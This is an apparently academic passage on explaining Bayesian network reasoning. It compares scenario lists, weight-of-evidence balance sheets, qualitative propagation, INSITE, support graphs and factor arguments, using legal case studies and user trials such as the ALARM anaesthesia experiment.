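### Measuring a story's quality and support

Vlek and colleagues took three of Pennington and Hastie's qualities of a good story and gave each a definition in terms of the network. They added a measure of how the evidence affects the story:

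| Property | Definition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every event fits a slot in some scheme, and every slot has an event | The modeller fills any gaps before building the network |
| Consistency | No set of its events has a joint probability of 0 | An inconsistent story's scenario node gets probability 0 |
| Plausibility | P(V) for an event; P(V₂ given V₁) for a connection | The report lists those at or below 0.01 |
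| Evidential support | P(scenario given evidence) / P(scenario) | The report turns the ratio into a phrase |

Completeness is the weakest of these. Nobody had compiled a collection of schemes, so in the case study Vlek and colleagues derived the scheme from the same story that had to fit it. Filling gaps is also risky. A modeller can complete "Jane stabbed Mark, Mark died" by adding a fight and a knife, but a different scheme would make it self-defence. Vlek and colleagues would model both versions. Extra events should make a story less probable, but a story whose scenario node has a prior of 0.001 keeps that prior however many events the modeller adds.

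Plausibility is more useful because it shows where evidence would matter most. A story cannot be true unless each of its events is, so conclusive proof of an event V multiplies the story's probability by 1 / P(V). Proof makes the story 100 times as probable if V had a prior of 0.01, but only twice as probable if the prior was 0.5. The report therefore lists each implausible event and whether any evidence supports it. Vlek and colleagues call the unsupported ones *evidential gaps*. In a rival story about Mark's death, Jane drops the knife and Mark falls on it. The report lists two gaps for this story, the fall and his death from it, and gives it a posterior of 0.01, compared with 0.97 for the stabbing.

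Evidential support is the same quantity as explanatory power. Vlek and colleagues preferred it to the likelihood ratio because it applies to one story at a time. A likelihood ratio is most useful for comparing two hypotheses that exclude each other and cover every possibility. A ratio between 1 and 10 counts as weak support, up to 100 as moderate, up to 1,000 as strong, and above that as very strong. Ratios below 1 count as attacks and are graded on a matching scale.

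A story's prior limits how much support the story can receive, which a reader would not notice from the scale. A posterior cannot exceed 1, so the support for a story with a prior of 0.001 cannot exceed 1,000, and no evidence for that story, however conclusive, could count as "very strong".

### A body in the countryside

Vlek and colleagues tested the method on a Dutch appeal case, using invented names. Bert had killed Chris in a house in town, and someone had moved the body to the countryside. A court convicted Adam of helping to move it, partly because traces on the body matched his DNA. All three men had been involved in growing cannabis. The defence could say that the DNA had reached the body from a couch at the plantation, where Adam often stayed. The court of appeal also considered whether Bert had wrapped the body in a blanket that Adam had slept under, and it acquitted Adam.

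The network contains these three stories and seven findings. Besides the DNA, the findings are a hair on some duct tape that matched Adam's, traces of Adam in Bert's car, phone calls between the two men that night, Bert's conviction, the place where the body lay, and the absence of Adam's car from surveillance footage. An expert had called the DNA match "much more likely" if Adam carried the body than if it came from the plantation in some other way. Vlek and colleagues turned such remarks into numbers:

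| Story | Chance of the DNA match | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam helped Bert move the body | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.530 |
| Bert moved it alone | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.118 |
| Bert moved it alone in the blanket | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.291 |

The first story is the most probable, but its probability of 0.53 is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Vlek and colleagues conclude that the result supports the acquittal.

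The phrases in the report are much less helpful than these numbers, because every finding gets the same phrase in all three stories. The DNA match is "moderate evidence to support" each of them, although in the table it is about ten times as probable in the first story as in the second. The combined evidence is "strong" for all three. The report says that five of the seven findings distinguish between the stories, but not which story they favour. It would help to state how much more probable each finding is in one story than in another.

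The posteriors of the second and third stories are also closer than one would expect. The DNA match alone should favour the blanket story by nine to one, but its posterior is only two and a half times as high as the other's. This may be because the constraint applies to the scenario nodes and not to the events, so the network can still allow a blanket when the scenario node for "Bert moved it alone" is true.

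The equal priors also affect the result, because the possibility that Bert acted alone appears as two stories and so starts with twice the probability of the story in which Adam helped. If the two stories about Bert acting alone had shared a single prior of 0.001, the story in which Adam helped would have had about 0.72 of the three stories' total probability instead of 0.56. Neither figure proves guilt, but the difference between them does not come from the evidence.

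### The story nobody listed

The blanket story shows how leaving out an explanation can change a comparison. Without the blanket story, the first story would have 0.530 / (0.530 + 0.118), or 82 percent, of the total probability of the listed stories. Including it lowers that share to 56 percent, even though the evidence is the same.

Comparing the listed stories can show which is more probable, but not whether any of them is probable. Suppose the prosecution's story has a joint probability with the evidence of 0.002 and the defence's has 0.0005. The prosecution's story is then four times as probable as the defence's. If these were the only possible stories, its posterior probability would be 0.8. But if stories that nobody has proposed have a total joint probability with the evidence of 0.0075, its posterior probability is only 0.2.

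A modeller can leave room for "none of these", as Vlek and colleagues do. Their three posteriors add up to 0.94, leaving 0.06. But the modeller must then estimate how probable the evidence would be if every listed story were false, which is difficult without a story to imagine. In their network, that probability depends partly on the figures for events when the scenario nodes are false, which were calculated by subtraction rather than judged directly.

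When every possible cause of an event is rare, the way an expert reports the comparison can mislead listeners. For example, a death may be either a murder, with a prior probability of one in a million, or a freak accident, with a prior probability of two in a million. The expert can put both figures in the prior odds of murder to accident, which are one to two, and say that the death itself favours neither. Or the expert can say that the death is 500,000 times more probable if there was a murder than if there was not, and leave listeners to combine this with prior odds of one in a million. Both methods give final odds of one to two, but many listeners will remember the 500,000. Mackor and Prakken use two case studies in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* to propose that the first method is less likely to cause errors of reasoning.

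Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real case, so it is hard to test how well a network performs when a story is missing. In *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*, van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023) simulated a world of agents who sometimes commit crimes, and recorded how often each event occurred. They report that networks built by hand from scenarios matched the simulated frequencies about as well as networks that an algorithm built from the simulation's statistics. Both kinds were accurate for most combinations of evidence.

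*Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) then used such a simulation to compare four ways of modelling rival scenarios. The comparison had five criteria, covering how well each method represented the simulated world and how much computation it needed. The methods performed well when the network included every possible scenario. When some scenarios were missing, some methods produced posterior probabilities for the remaining ones that differed from the true frequencies. The method that defines a scenario as a conjunction of events performed well in both settings.

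That result makes sense because the probability of a conjunction follows from the probabilities of its events, so the probability of a missing story need not be divided among the listed ones. But using conjunctions does not help if the network omits the event that matters, such as the use of a blanket.

### From what happened to what the law requires

In Dutch law, murder requires an intentional and premeditated killing, so a judge who is certain that one person killed another may still have to acquit the killer of murder. *Building a Stronger Case* (van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2024) adds these requirements to scenario networks, which then have one layer for the story, one for the evidence and one for the law. In the legal layer, "murder" has probability 1 if intent, premeditation and killing are all true, and 0 otherwise. Rules connect the layers by specifying which events count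 as which legal facts. For example, shooting at someone with a sten gun, a type of submachine gun, counts as intent.

They tried this on a case from the village of Wamel, where someone shot Kevin dead near two barns. Francis, the suspect, had apparently lured Kevin there with a plan to steal cannabis. Kevin's friend Sander first said that Francis was at the barns and later said that he had seen nobody else there. With probabilities that the modellers chose themselves, the network gives:

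| Evidence | Francis guilty of murder | Francis guilty of complicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| All, with only Sander's first statement | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| All, with only Sander's second statement | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| All, with both statements | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that, with both statements, neither crime is certain enough for a conviction. They also suggest that each side could use the legal layer to see where to look for evidence. The prosecution, for instance, has good support for premeditation but needs more to show that it was Francis who fired.

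The figures in each of the last three rows add up to 1, which leaves practically no probability that Francis is guilty of neither crime. This is partly because the rules count the plan to lure Kevin to the barn as aid to the killer, while no variable represents whether Francis knew that anyone meant to shoot Kevin. If Francis planned only a theft and a third person turned up with a gun, the network would still treat his role as complicity, so a missing legal distinction can have the same effect as a missing story.

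Van Leeuwen and colleagues present the network as a proof of concept and say that legal experts should write the rules. They also acknowledge that lawyers may disagree about whether an event counts as a legal fact, a disagreement that a table of ones and zeros cannot express.

### Where the numbers come from

Courts have been reluctant to accept Bayesian networks that model a whole case. Hampson and van Leeuwen, in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, count three Dutch trials in which the prosecution (twice) or the defence (once) presented a Bayesian analysis of the complete case. All three courts declined to use the analysis, citing doubts about its reliability. In 2010, the Court of Appeal in England ruled against using Bayes' theorem to evaluate evidence, except for DNA and possibly other areas with a firm statistical base.

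The main objection is that most of the numbers have no such basis. Laboratories can measure how common a DNA profile is, but the probability that Adam carried a body can't be measured that way. Mackor (2026) points out in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* that reliable statistics are usually unavailable for the prior odds in a criminal case. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018) built a network of an entire murder case, known as Simonshaven. Meester (2020) criticised this analysis and another of the same case in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*. Hampson and van Leeuwen cite his reply for the concern that exact figures can make subjective assumptions look rigorous. Judges without training in probability may also rely too much on the person who built the network, who then influences the verdict.

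Defenders answer that a judge who uses no numbers still has to make the same assumptions. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, replying to the English ruling, separate the assumptions, which a court can dispute, from the calculation, which they say needs no more explanation than long division on a calculator. This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts the arithmetic, but it does not make the assumptions easier to justify. A court can dispute them only if someone shows which ones matter.

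Different modellers also produce different networks. Hampson and van Leeuwen each modelled the same Dutch appeal court verdict, which convicted a man of robbing a supermarket. One built a network of 24 variables in about three hours, and the other built one of 52 variables in nine and a half. The smaller network's size was partly due to a limit in the free version of the software. Neither modeller thought their network represented all the evidence in the verdict.

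Hampson and van Leeuwen wanted to know whether a network without numbers, which would avoid the main objection, could serve as a "double-check" on a court's reasoning. Drawing the graphs exposed gaps, such as the court's assumption that the man in the shop and the man near the car were the same person. But neither modeller found a fallacy in the verdict. Both revised their graphs when they started to fill in the probabilities, and in doing so one of them realised that the colour of the robber's gun needed its own variable. Having to supply a number can therefore be useful even if nobody should rely on it.

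In 2026, Van Leeuwen and Hampson agreed on a joint network of the robbery, with 51 variables, and checked whether its behaviour made sense to them. In *Casing the Joint*, they started with a probability of guilt of 0.0001, a rough estimate based on the number of gun-owning men in the area, and then entered the evidence piece by piece. The evidence about the car showed one advantage of using a network. The match in brand raised the probability of guilt from 0.73 to 0.87. Two further findings had likelihood ratios of 12 and 14 on their own, and multiplying them would have raised the probability above 0.99. The network gave 0.89, because all three findings concern the same car.

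Other results looked wrong to van Leeuwen and Hampson. The evidence about the gun had no effect on the probability of guilt, and one witness's report that the robber had a tattoo on his neck made little difference, although the defendant had none. With 16 pieces of evidence, they could try all 65,536 combinations. They found two sets of six findings that kept the probability of guilt above one half whatever the other ten showed, but they thought both sets were too weak to justify that result.

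These checks compare a network with its makers' intuitions, which van Leeuwen and Hampson acknowledge may be wrong. They are still a good way to find the assumptions on which a result depends. The last piece of evidence raised the probability of guilt from 0.78 to 0.998. With a prior ten times smaller, the probability before that evidence would have been about 0.26. This last piece was the testimony of a woman who had been in the shop. She at first recognised only the robber's accent, and identified him as her former partner after hearing who the defendant was. The network gave this identification a likelihood ratio of 141, the highest of any finding, and both modellers considered that far too high.

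## What scenarios show and hide compared with other explanations

When the dog barks, the probability that Harry has a cold rises from 0.27 to 0.45. Barking doesn't cause colds, so Harry might reasonably ask why the probability rose. The forms of explanation below all use the same network, but each gives him different information about the rise.

### Listing every story

The most complete answer gives the probability of every possible story before and after the barking:

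| Story | Before barking | After barking |
|---|---|---|
| No cold, cat, allergy, no dog | 0.633 | 0 |
| No cold, cat, allergy, dog | 0.099 | 0.552 |
| Cold, no cat, no dog | 0.113 | 0 |
| Cold, no cat, dog | 0.069 | 0.383 |
| Cold, cat, allergy, no dog | 0.061 | 0 |
| Cold, cat, allergy, dog | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| Cold, cat, no allergy, no dog | 0.014 | 0 |
| Cold, cat, no allergy, dog | 0.002 | 0.012 |

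Barking proves that there is a dog, so it rules out the four stories without one, which had a total probability of 0.82. Most of that came from the story in which a cat left the marks and made Harry sneeze. The four stories with a dog keep their proportions, and each becomes about 5.6 times as probable. The barking also raises the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.45, because stories with a cold make up a larger share of the probability among the stories with a dog.

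This account is exact, and Harry can check every figure by multiplication. But the table grows exponentially with the number of relevant variables.

Printing only the posterior of each variable adds one line per variable. These figures are also exact, but they don't show why a dog makes a cat less probable.

### A balance sheet for the evidence

A balance sheet gives each finding a number for or against the conclusion. The usual number is the *weight of evidence*, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed. In the version that Šutovský takes from work by David Madigan and colleagues, the weight of a finding e for a target D is

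W(D : e) = 100 × log₁₀ [ P(e | D) / P(e | not D) ]

Both probabilities take into account the findings already entered. A weight of 100 multiplies the odds of the target by ten, and a weight of 30 roughly doubles them. Because the weights are logarithms, they add up like entries in an account:

| Entry | For a cold | Against a cold |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds (0.08 to 0.92) | | 106 |
| Sneezing | 110 | |
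| Paw marks | | 48 |
| Barking | 35 | |
| Balance | | 9 |

A balance of 9 against a cold means the probability of a cold is 0.45. Harry learns that the barking multiplied the odds of a cold by 2.2 and counted about a third as much as the sneezing. A list of scenarios doesn't give him this information.

However, the weights depend on the order in which he made the observations:

| Finding | Sneezing, marks, barking | Sneezing, barking, marks | Marks, barking, sneezing |
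|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | +110 | +110 | +97 |
| Paw marks | −48 | −13 | 0 |
| Barking | +35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +97 | +97 | +97 |

If Harry had heard the dog before noticing the marks, the barking would have had no weight, because a dog is relevant to whether he has a cold only because it could explain the marks. If he had sneezed last, the sneezing would have received all the weight.

GLADYS, a 1980s program for dyspepsia, was one of the first to print such a balance sheet. Its designers worked with simple networks. The order of the findings doesn't matter if they are independent of one another once the diagnosis is fixed, but Harry's findings are not.

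Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, avoid the problem by measuring how much each finding changes the probability when all the others are already known. For Harry, the sneezing adds 36.8 percentage points to the probability of a cold, the barking adds 18.1 and the paw marks subtract 7.5. These figures don't depend on the order of the findings, but their sum, 47.4 points, no longer matches the 36.8 points by which the evidence as a whole raised the probability.

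When findings interact, Nyberg and colleagues also state what a finding would contribute without the others. The barking contributes nothing without the paw marks and 18 points with them. Harry learns more from these two figures than from any single weight, because he can see that the marks connect the barking to his cold.

### Tracing the direction of each influence

Qualitative belief propagation answers Harry's question by following the path from the barking to the cold. Henrion and Druzdzel give a trace in four steps. It contains no numbers, so the last column below adds the probabilities from the network:

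| Step | Sign of the influence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Barking is evidence for a dog | + | Dog: 0.18 to 1.00 |
| A dog helps explain the paw marks, so they are weaker evidence for a cat | − | Cat: 0.82 to 0.62 |
| A less probable cat makes an allergy attack less probable | + | Allergy: 0.80 to 0.60 |
| A less probable allergy attack explains less of the sneezing, so a cold becomes more probable | − | Cold: 0.27 to 0.45 |

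An influence between two events is positive if making one more probable makes the other more probable, and negative if it makes the other less probable. The signs along a path multiply. The path from barking to a cold has two positive and two negative influences, so barking makes a cold more probable.

Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, in *Zooming in on Trade-offs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, set out the rules for combining signs. An arrow has the same sign in both directions, so a cat is evidence for an allergy attack and an attack is evidence for a cat. If several paths connect two variables, the program adds their signs:

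| Signs | Along one path | Across parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| ? and + or − | ? | ? |
| ? and 0 | 0 | ? |

The question mark means that the direction is unknown.

Multiplying the signs of the arrows doesn't work where two arrows meet at a common effect. If nobody has any evidence about the effect, its causes do not influence each other. If somebody has observed it, the sign between the causes is that of their *product synergy*. This is negative when the condition for explaining away holds, as it does for both Harry's sneezing and the paw marks:

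P(c | both) × P(c | neither) < P(c | a only) × P(c | b only)

A larger left side makes the sign positive, and equality makes it zero.

The sign also depends on what was observed. If Harry had not sneezed, the program would use the probabilities of not sneezing. Both sides would then equal 0.01, so an allergy attack would not change the probability of a cold.

Other unobserved causes of the effect complicate the test. Suppose an alarm has one of two kinds of wiring. One kind lets it sound only if two switches are both on, the other only if both are off. If the alarm sounds and Harry knows the wiring, he knows the position of both switches, so he learns nothing new about one by looking at the other. If he doesn't know the wiring, seeing that one switch is on proves that the other is on too. The test gives zero for each kind of wiring separately, but when the wiring is unknown, the true influence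 between the switches is positive. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Henrion, 2013; first published in 1993) gives a new definition of product synergy for such cases.

The first version of propagation worked only in networks with a single path between any two variables. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, extended it to networks with loops and showed that it runs in polynomial time. It finishes quickly because a variable's sign can change at most twice, from 0 to plus or minus and then to a question mark.

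The trace does not show Harry how much the barking matters. If a dog left paw marks with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, the barking would raise the probability of a cold only from 0.23 to 0.27, but the trace would be identical.

Signs can also conflict. In an example from Renooij and colleagues, antibiotics reduce diarrhoea by curing typhoid fever but also cause it by disturbing the gut bacteria. One path is negative and the other positive, so the combined sign is a question mark. Question marks then spread to other variables, even if only a small part of the network contains a real conflict.

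Renooij and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the variable where the conflicting paths meet. Their program reports a conditional result, for example that the sign is negative if the path through typhoid is stronger. Renooij and van der Gaag had earlier proposed labelling influences as strong or weak, and other researchers use the numerical probabilities when signs conflict. Each remedy needs some information about the size of the influences, which plain signs leave out.

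### Searching for the findings and paths that matter

Harry's case has three findings and one path, but in a network with dozens of each, a program has to choose which to mention. INSITE, a program from the early 1990s, chooses by removing parts of the evidence or the network and recalculating. Suermondt and Cooper designed it for users who are surprised by a result (*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, 2022). These users may have too many findings to weigh, not know how a finding is connected to the conclusion, or disagree with the people who built the network.

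INSITE measures the cost of omitting a group of findings F by how far the target's probabilities move without them:

cost(F) = Σ P(d | all findings) × log [ P(d | all findings) / P(d | all findings except F) ]

The sum runs over the values d of the target. With logarithms to base 2, the costs for Harry's cold are:

| Findings omitted | Probability of a cold | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0 |
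| Sneezing | 0.08 | 0.707 |
| Barking | 0.27 | 0.108 |
| Paw marks | 0.52 | 0.016 |
| Paw marks and barking | 0.52 | 0.016 |

A finding matters if omitting it changes the conclusion by more than a threshold, say 0.05. If INSITE checks the findings one at a time, it keeps the sneezing and the barking and drops the paw marks. This selection passes the program's test, because leaving out all the omitted findings together changes the conclusion little. But the barking has no effect without the paw marks, so the explanation would include the barking and leave out the reason it matters.

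Checking every group gives a different result. The paw marks and the barking nearly cancel each other out, so the sneezing alone is enough to explain why the probability rose from 0.08 to about 0.45. This summarizes the evidence sensibly but does not answer Harry's question about the barking. He would do better to ask INSITE about the barking directly, since it can also explain the effect of a single finding.

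The number of groups doubles with each additional finding. INSITE therefore estimates how long the full search would take, and checks the findings one at a time if that is too long.

Next it looks for the paths that carry the influence. It removes variables that are not on any path from an important finding to the target, then drops paths containing a variable whose probability has hardly changed. The exception is a common effect such as the paw marks, because evidence about it connects its causes even if its own probability hardly changes. Finally, it tests individual arrows by cutting them. An arrow belongs in the explanation if cutting it leaves the target's prior about the same but noticeably changes the posterior.

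INSITE also flags findings and paths that conflict with the overall result. In Harry's case it would flag the paw marks, because removing them makes a cold more probable, while removing all the evidence makes a cold less probable. The method works in networks with loops and with any algorithm for calculating posteriors. Šutovský reports that it ran in a reasonable time on the 37-variable ALARM network, although it can take exponential time in the worst case.

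### Turning paths into arguments

*Support graphs* present the same kind of path as an argument. In *Explaining Legal Bayesian Networks Using Support Graphs*, by Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, the program starts from the target and adds the variables that can directly support or weaken it, which are its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects. It repeats this for each added variable, and keeps a list of forbidden variables for each branch so that it doesn't combine steps in a way the network rules out.

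The graph for Harry's cold has two branches. One contains only the sneezing, and the other runs from the cold to the allergy to the cat, where it divides. The paw marks support the cat directly, while the barking supports the dog, which weakens the case for the cat.

Timmer and colleagues label each branch with a likelihood ratio for all the evidence on it, and point out that this hides the individual contributions. Once the sneezing is known, the paw marks and the barking together multiply the odds of a cold by 0.74. If the branch showed only that figure, Harry would see evidence against a cold, even though the barking favours one.

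The same evidence can also appear in two branches. In the case study, a DNA match supports both the claim that a man named Jack stabbed a woman named Lulu and the claim that he was near her home. The match has a ratio of 498 on one branch, and the other branch, which adds a witness, has a ratio of 594. A reader who multiplied the two figures would count the DNA twice.

Support graphs are better than scenarios at showing where an argument is open to attack. The program keeps unobserved variables in the graph and greys them out. In the Lulu case, one such variable is whether the blood at the scene came from the offender. If it did not, the DNA match proves little about the stabbing. A defence lawyer would learn more from that grey box than from a list of the most probable stories, because the blood may come from the offender in every story on the list.

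*Factor arguments* also follow paths but give each one a strength. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) proposed the approach, and *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) developed it. The program follows a path from a finding through successive probability tables and estimates how much each table shifts belief in the next variable. For a yes-or-no target, an argument's strength is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the target's odds. The program presents the strongest arguments first.

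The program's main advance over a list of paths is that it tests whether two arguments belong together. Suppose C is true only if A and B are both true, and A and B each have a probability of 0.5. Learning A triples the odds of C, and so does learning B. If the arguments were independent, learning both would multiply the odds by nine, but it makes C certain, so the program has to present them as one argument.

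Harry's findings interact too. On their own, the paw marks and the barking leave the odds of a cold unchanged, while the sneezing multiplies them by 12.6. All three together multiply them by 9.3. A program that allows only a small difference between these two numbers would join the findings into one argument. A program that allows a larger difference could treat them as separate, and would then leave out the barking because it has no effect by itself.

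The text can also contrast what an effect usually suggests with what it suggests once another cause is known. In Harry's case, it could state that paw marks usually suggest a cat, but less strongly once a dog is known to be there.

In an example from Babakov and colleagues, a car with anti-lock brakes and no airbags was in an accident, and medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raise the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. In one of the two arguments, the brakes suggest a mild accident, the medical costs suggest a severe one, and together they "weakly" raise the likelihood of severe damage. The reader sees the conflict, but not how many percentage points each fact contributed, which several participants in their study wanted to know.

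The strengths are approximate. Sevilla and colleagues tested the method on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. When they rebuilt the posteriors from the arguments, the average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, although the estimates ranked the probabilities much as a standard algorithm did. An error of that size is close to the 0.18 that the barking adds to the probability of Harry's cold. In large networks, the program also has to limit the length of paths and the number it combines, because the number of possible arguments grows very quickly.

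### What the scenarios add and leave out

QIQ's text for all the evidence shows Harry how probable a cold is and what could have happened, but not what the barking changed, because every story in it includes a dog.

To find out, he also needs the list from before the barking. Under QIQ's 10 percent rule, that list would contain five stories, which together have 97 percent of the probability. The most probable would be "no cold, cat causing allergy, no dog" at 0.63. It is missing from the later list, so he can see that the barking ruled it out. The two short lists give him most of the information in the table of eight stories.

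Two lists can also resolve the conflict in the antibiotics example. Suppose the probability of typhoid is 0.3 without antibiotics and 0.05 with them, and the probability of disturbed gut bacteria is 0.1 without and 0.4 with them. Typhoid causes diarrhoea with probability 0.8, and disturbed bacteria cause it with probability 0.3:

| Story that ends in diarrhoea | Without antibiotics | With antibiotics |
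|---|---|---|
| Typhoid only | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Disturbed bacteria only | 0.021 | 0.114 |
| Both | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Total | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Antibiotics make diarrhoea less probable here because they prevent more of it through typhoid than they cause through the bacteria. If typhoid were rarer, with a probability of 0.05 without antibiotics and 0.01 with them, antibiotics would raise the probability of diarrhoea from 0.069 to 0.127, even though the signs would be the same.

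The loop in this network causes no difficulty, because the probability of a complete story is a product no matter how many paths connect its events. Stories also keep interacting causes together. If C requires both A and B, the story contains both, so there is no need to divide the credit between them.

A list of scenarios doesn't show which of the network's numbers are doubtful. For example, the 0.1 for unknown causes of paw marks is probably a guess. Changing it to 0 or 0.2 would barely affect the final probability of a cold, which would be 0.43 or 0.46 respectively. But the barking would add 26 percentage points if the number were 0 and only 13 if it were 0.2, so the explanation of the change depends heavily on the guess. The final probability is more sensitive to the prior probability of a cold. If that prior were above 0.097 instead of 0.08, a cold would be more likely than not.

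Finding such weak points requires a sensitivity analysis, which changes the entries in the probability tables and records the effect on the target. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) applies this to a network learned from data. It also calculates how much of the uncertainty about a target Y is due to another variable X:

S = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y)

Var is the variance, and E(Y | X) is the average value of Y for a given value of X. After Harry has noticed the paw marks, finding out whether there is a cat would on average remove 61 percent of the variance in whether he has a cold. Listening for barking would remove less than 2 percent, because he would probably hear none. Looking for the cat would therefore have been a much better test, even though the barking had a large effect when he heard it.

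Scenarios give only limited help with such questions about new evidence. If every story mentions the newly observed variable, Harry can cross out the stories that the evidence contradicts and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If he sees a cat after hearing the dog, he crosses out the story with a cold and no cat, and the probability of a cold falls to 0.11. He can't do this for itchy eyes or anything else the stories leave out. If the original list was incomplete, an omitted story may also become one of the most probable.

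### Which form to use

The best form of explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. Scenarios suit someone who wants to understand how a conclusion could be true or false, if a few scenarios cover most of the probability. They are especially useful when causes act together or when paths conflict. If the reader asks about a change, the program should also print the list of scenarios from before it.

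Someone who has to judge a particular finding, such as a doctor who suspects a laboratory error, needs to know how much that finding contributes to the conclusion. A balance sheet is enough when the findings are nearly independent given the diagnosis. Otherwise the program should give the finding's contribution both with and without the other findings it interacts with.

A propagation trace works best when there are few paths and their signs agree. The builders of a network can also use it before anyone has supplied the probabilities, to check whether the arrows have sensible effects. For Harry's question about the barking, the four steps with the probabilities beside them are probably the best short answer, because they give both the reason for the change and its size.

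When a network has many findings and paths, a search like INSITE's or a ranking of factor arguments can narrow down what to explain, as long as the program checks for findings that matter only in combination. Support graphs suit disputes, where each side wants to know which step to attack. The full numbers are worth printing for a small network or an audit. A reader who doubts the numbers themselves needs a sensitivity analysis, whichever explanation is used.

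## Testing whether the explanation helps its readers

Druzdzel and Henrion, who designed scenario-based explanation, presented it to a workshop on explanation in *Using scenarios to explain probabilistic inference* (1990). In the same year, they tested it on readers in a preliminary experiment, which Šutovský summarises. Practice with scenarios improved understanding more than practice without explanations, but not significantly more than practice with explanations based on belief propagation.

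Šutovský gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so the second result is hard to interpret. In a small experiment, a large difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance. With 20 people in each group, for example, 14 correct answers against 10 would not be significant. The first result also doesn't show that this particular kind of explanation helped, because people may understand a problem better after reading any relevant text about it. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference*, had already reported that explanations improved untrained users' understanding of a much simpler calculation, with one hypothesis and one observation.

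### Trainees and a network that was right

Suermondt and Cooper ran a more detailed trial, but they tested INSITE, which picks out influential findings and paths rather than producing stories. Six residents and seven fourth-year medical students with some training in anaesthesia each worked through ten cases. Each case included a short description of a patient in surgery and nine monitor readings. The trainees first wrote down their possible diagnoses unaided, then did so again after consulting ALARM, the network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. In half of the cases they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and in the other half they could also request INSITE's explanations of them.

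Suermondt and Cooper matched the trainees by experience and the cases by difficulty before assigning them at random. This produced 65 readings of each kind:

| Change or rating after using the computer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect share of the diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| Incorrect share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
| Trainee added a new incorrect diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
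| Trainee's planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Trainee's planned actions became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Trainee rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |
| Trainee rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged the diagnoses and the confidence of the actions.

Explanations mainly helped trainees avoid new mistakes, and helped only slightly in removing mistakes they had already made. Suermondt and Cooper report p-values of 0.01 for the growth in incorrect diagnoses and 0.03 for new incorrect diagnoses. Both are one-sided, so they count only chance results in favour of explanations. The two-sided values are 0.03 and 0.06. The tests also treat the 130 readings as independent, although they came from only 13 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

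A more basic limit is that ALARM was right in every case. Suermondt and Cooper had checked beforehand that it ranked the correct diagnosis first, partly to avoid misleading the trainees. This meant a trainee could improve just by agreeing with the computer. Suppose an explanation raises the share of people who accept the network's diagnosis from 70 to 90 percent, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. Accuracy then rises by 20 percentage points if the network is always right and falls by 20 points if it is always wrong. The trial cannot distinguish an explanation that helps people judge a conclusion from one that only persuades them to accept it.

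Suermondt and Cooper list this among their open questions. The trainees' ratings of ALARM are somewhat encouraging, because the trainees criticised its model more often when they could see its reasoning. However, the p-value for that difference was 0.10, and a reader who notices that a model is simple may still miss that its conclusion is wrong.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Šutovský tested his own method for explaining networks that monitor a population for disease outbreaks. He adapted the design of the INSITE trial and included wrong advice. The method groups patients with the same findings and shows how much each group changes the odds of an outbreak, so it too differs from a list of scenarios.

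His 22 participants, mostly graduate students, each judged 16 simulated cases. A case consisted of 11 days of patient counts from emergency departments. The participants first judged it from the counts alone, then again after seeing the network's probabilities, with an explanation in half of the cases. The figures below show the change from the first judgement to the second:

| Measure | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanation |
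|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probability of an outbreak | 0.64 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Outbreak disease correctly identified | 62.5% to 72.7% | 69.3% to 73.9% |

The explanations had no significant effect on these two measures, on estimates of the number of infected patients, or on participants' confidence. Šutovský calculated that he would have needed about 466 participants to confirm an effect as small as the one he observed on the probability of an outbreak.

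The errors in the first row are larger than the 0.5 that a person would get by always answering "50 percent". Šutovský suggests that participants relied on the prior probability of an outbreak, which their instructions gave as 0.05, although he had told them that the cases might not follow it. Because 14 of the 16 cases contained an outbreak, someone who always answered 0.05 would have had an average error of 0.84. The scoring therefore penalised people for using the prior, which a belief network should help them do.

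In two cases, Šutovský used an altered network that gave wrong advice about the disease. Participants had tables of the correct probabilities and had to say whether the computer's conclusions were consistent with them. This question addresses the gap in the INSITE trial, but Šutovský did not include the answers in his four analyses. He would have had few answers to analyse, since each participant saw one wrong case with an explanation and one without. He also thought participants had little motivation to understand the advice and concentrated on finishing the task.

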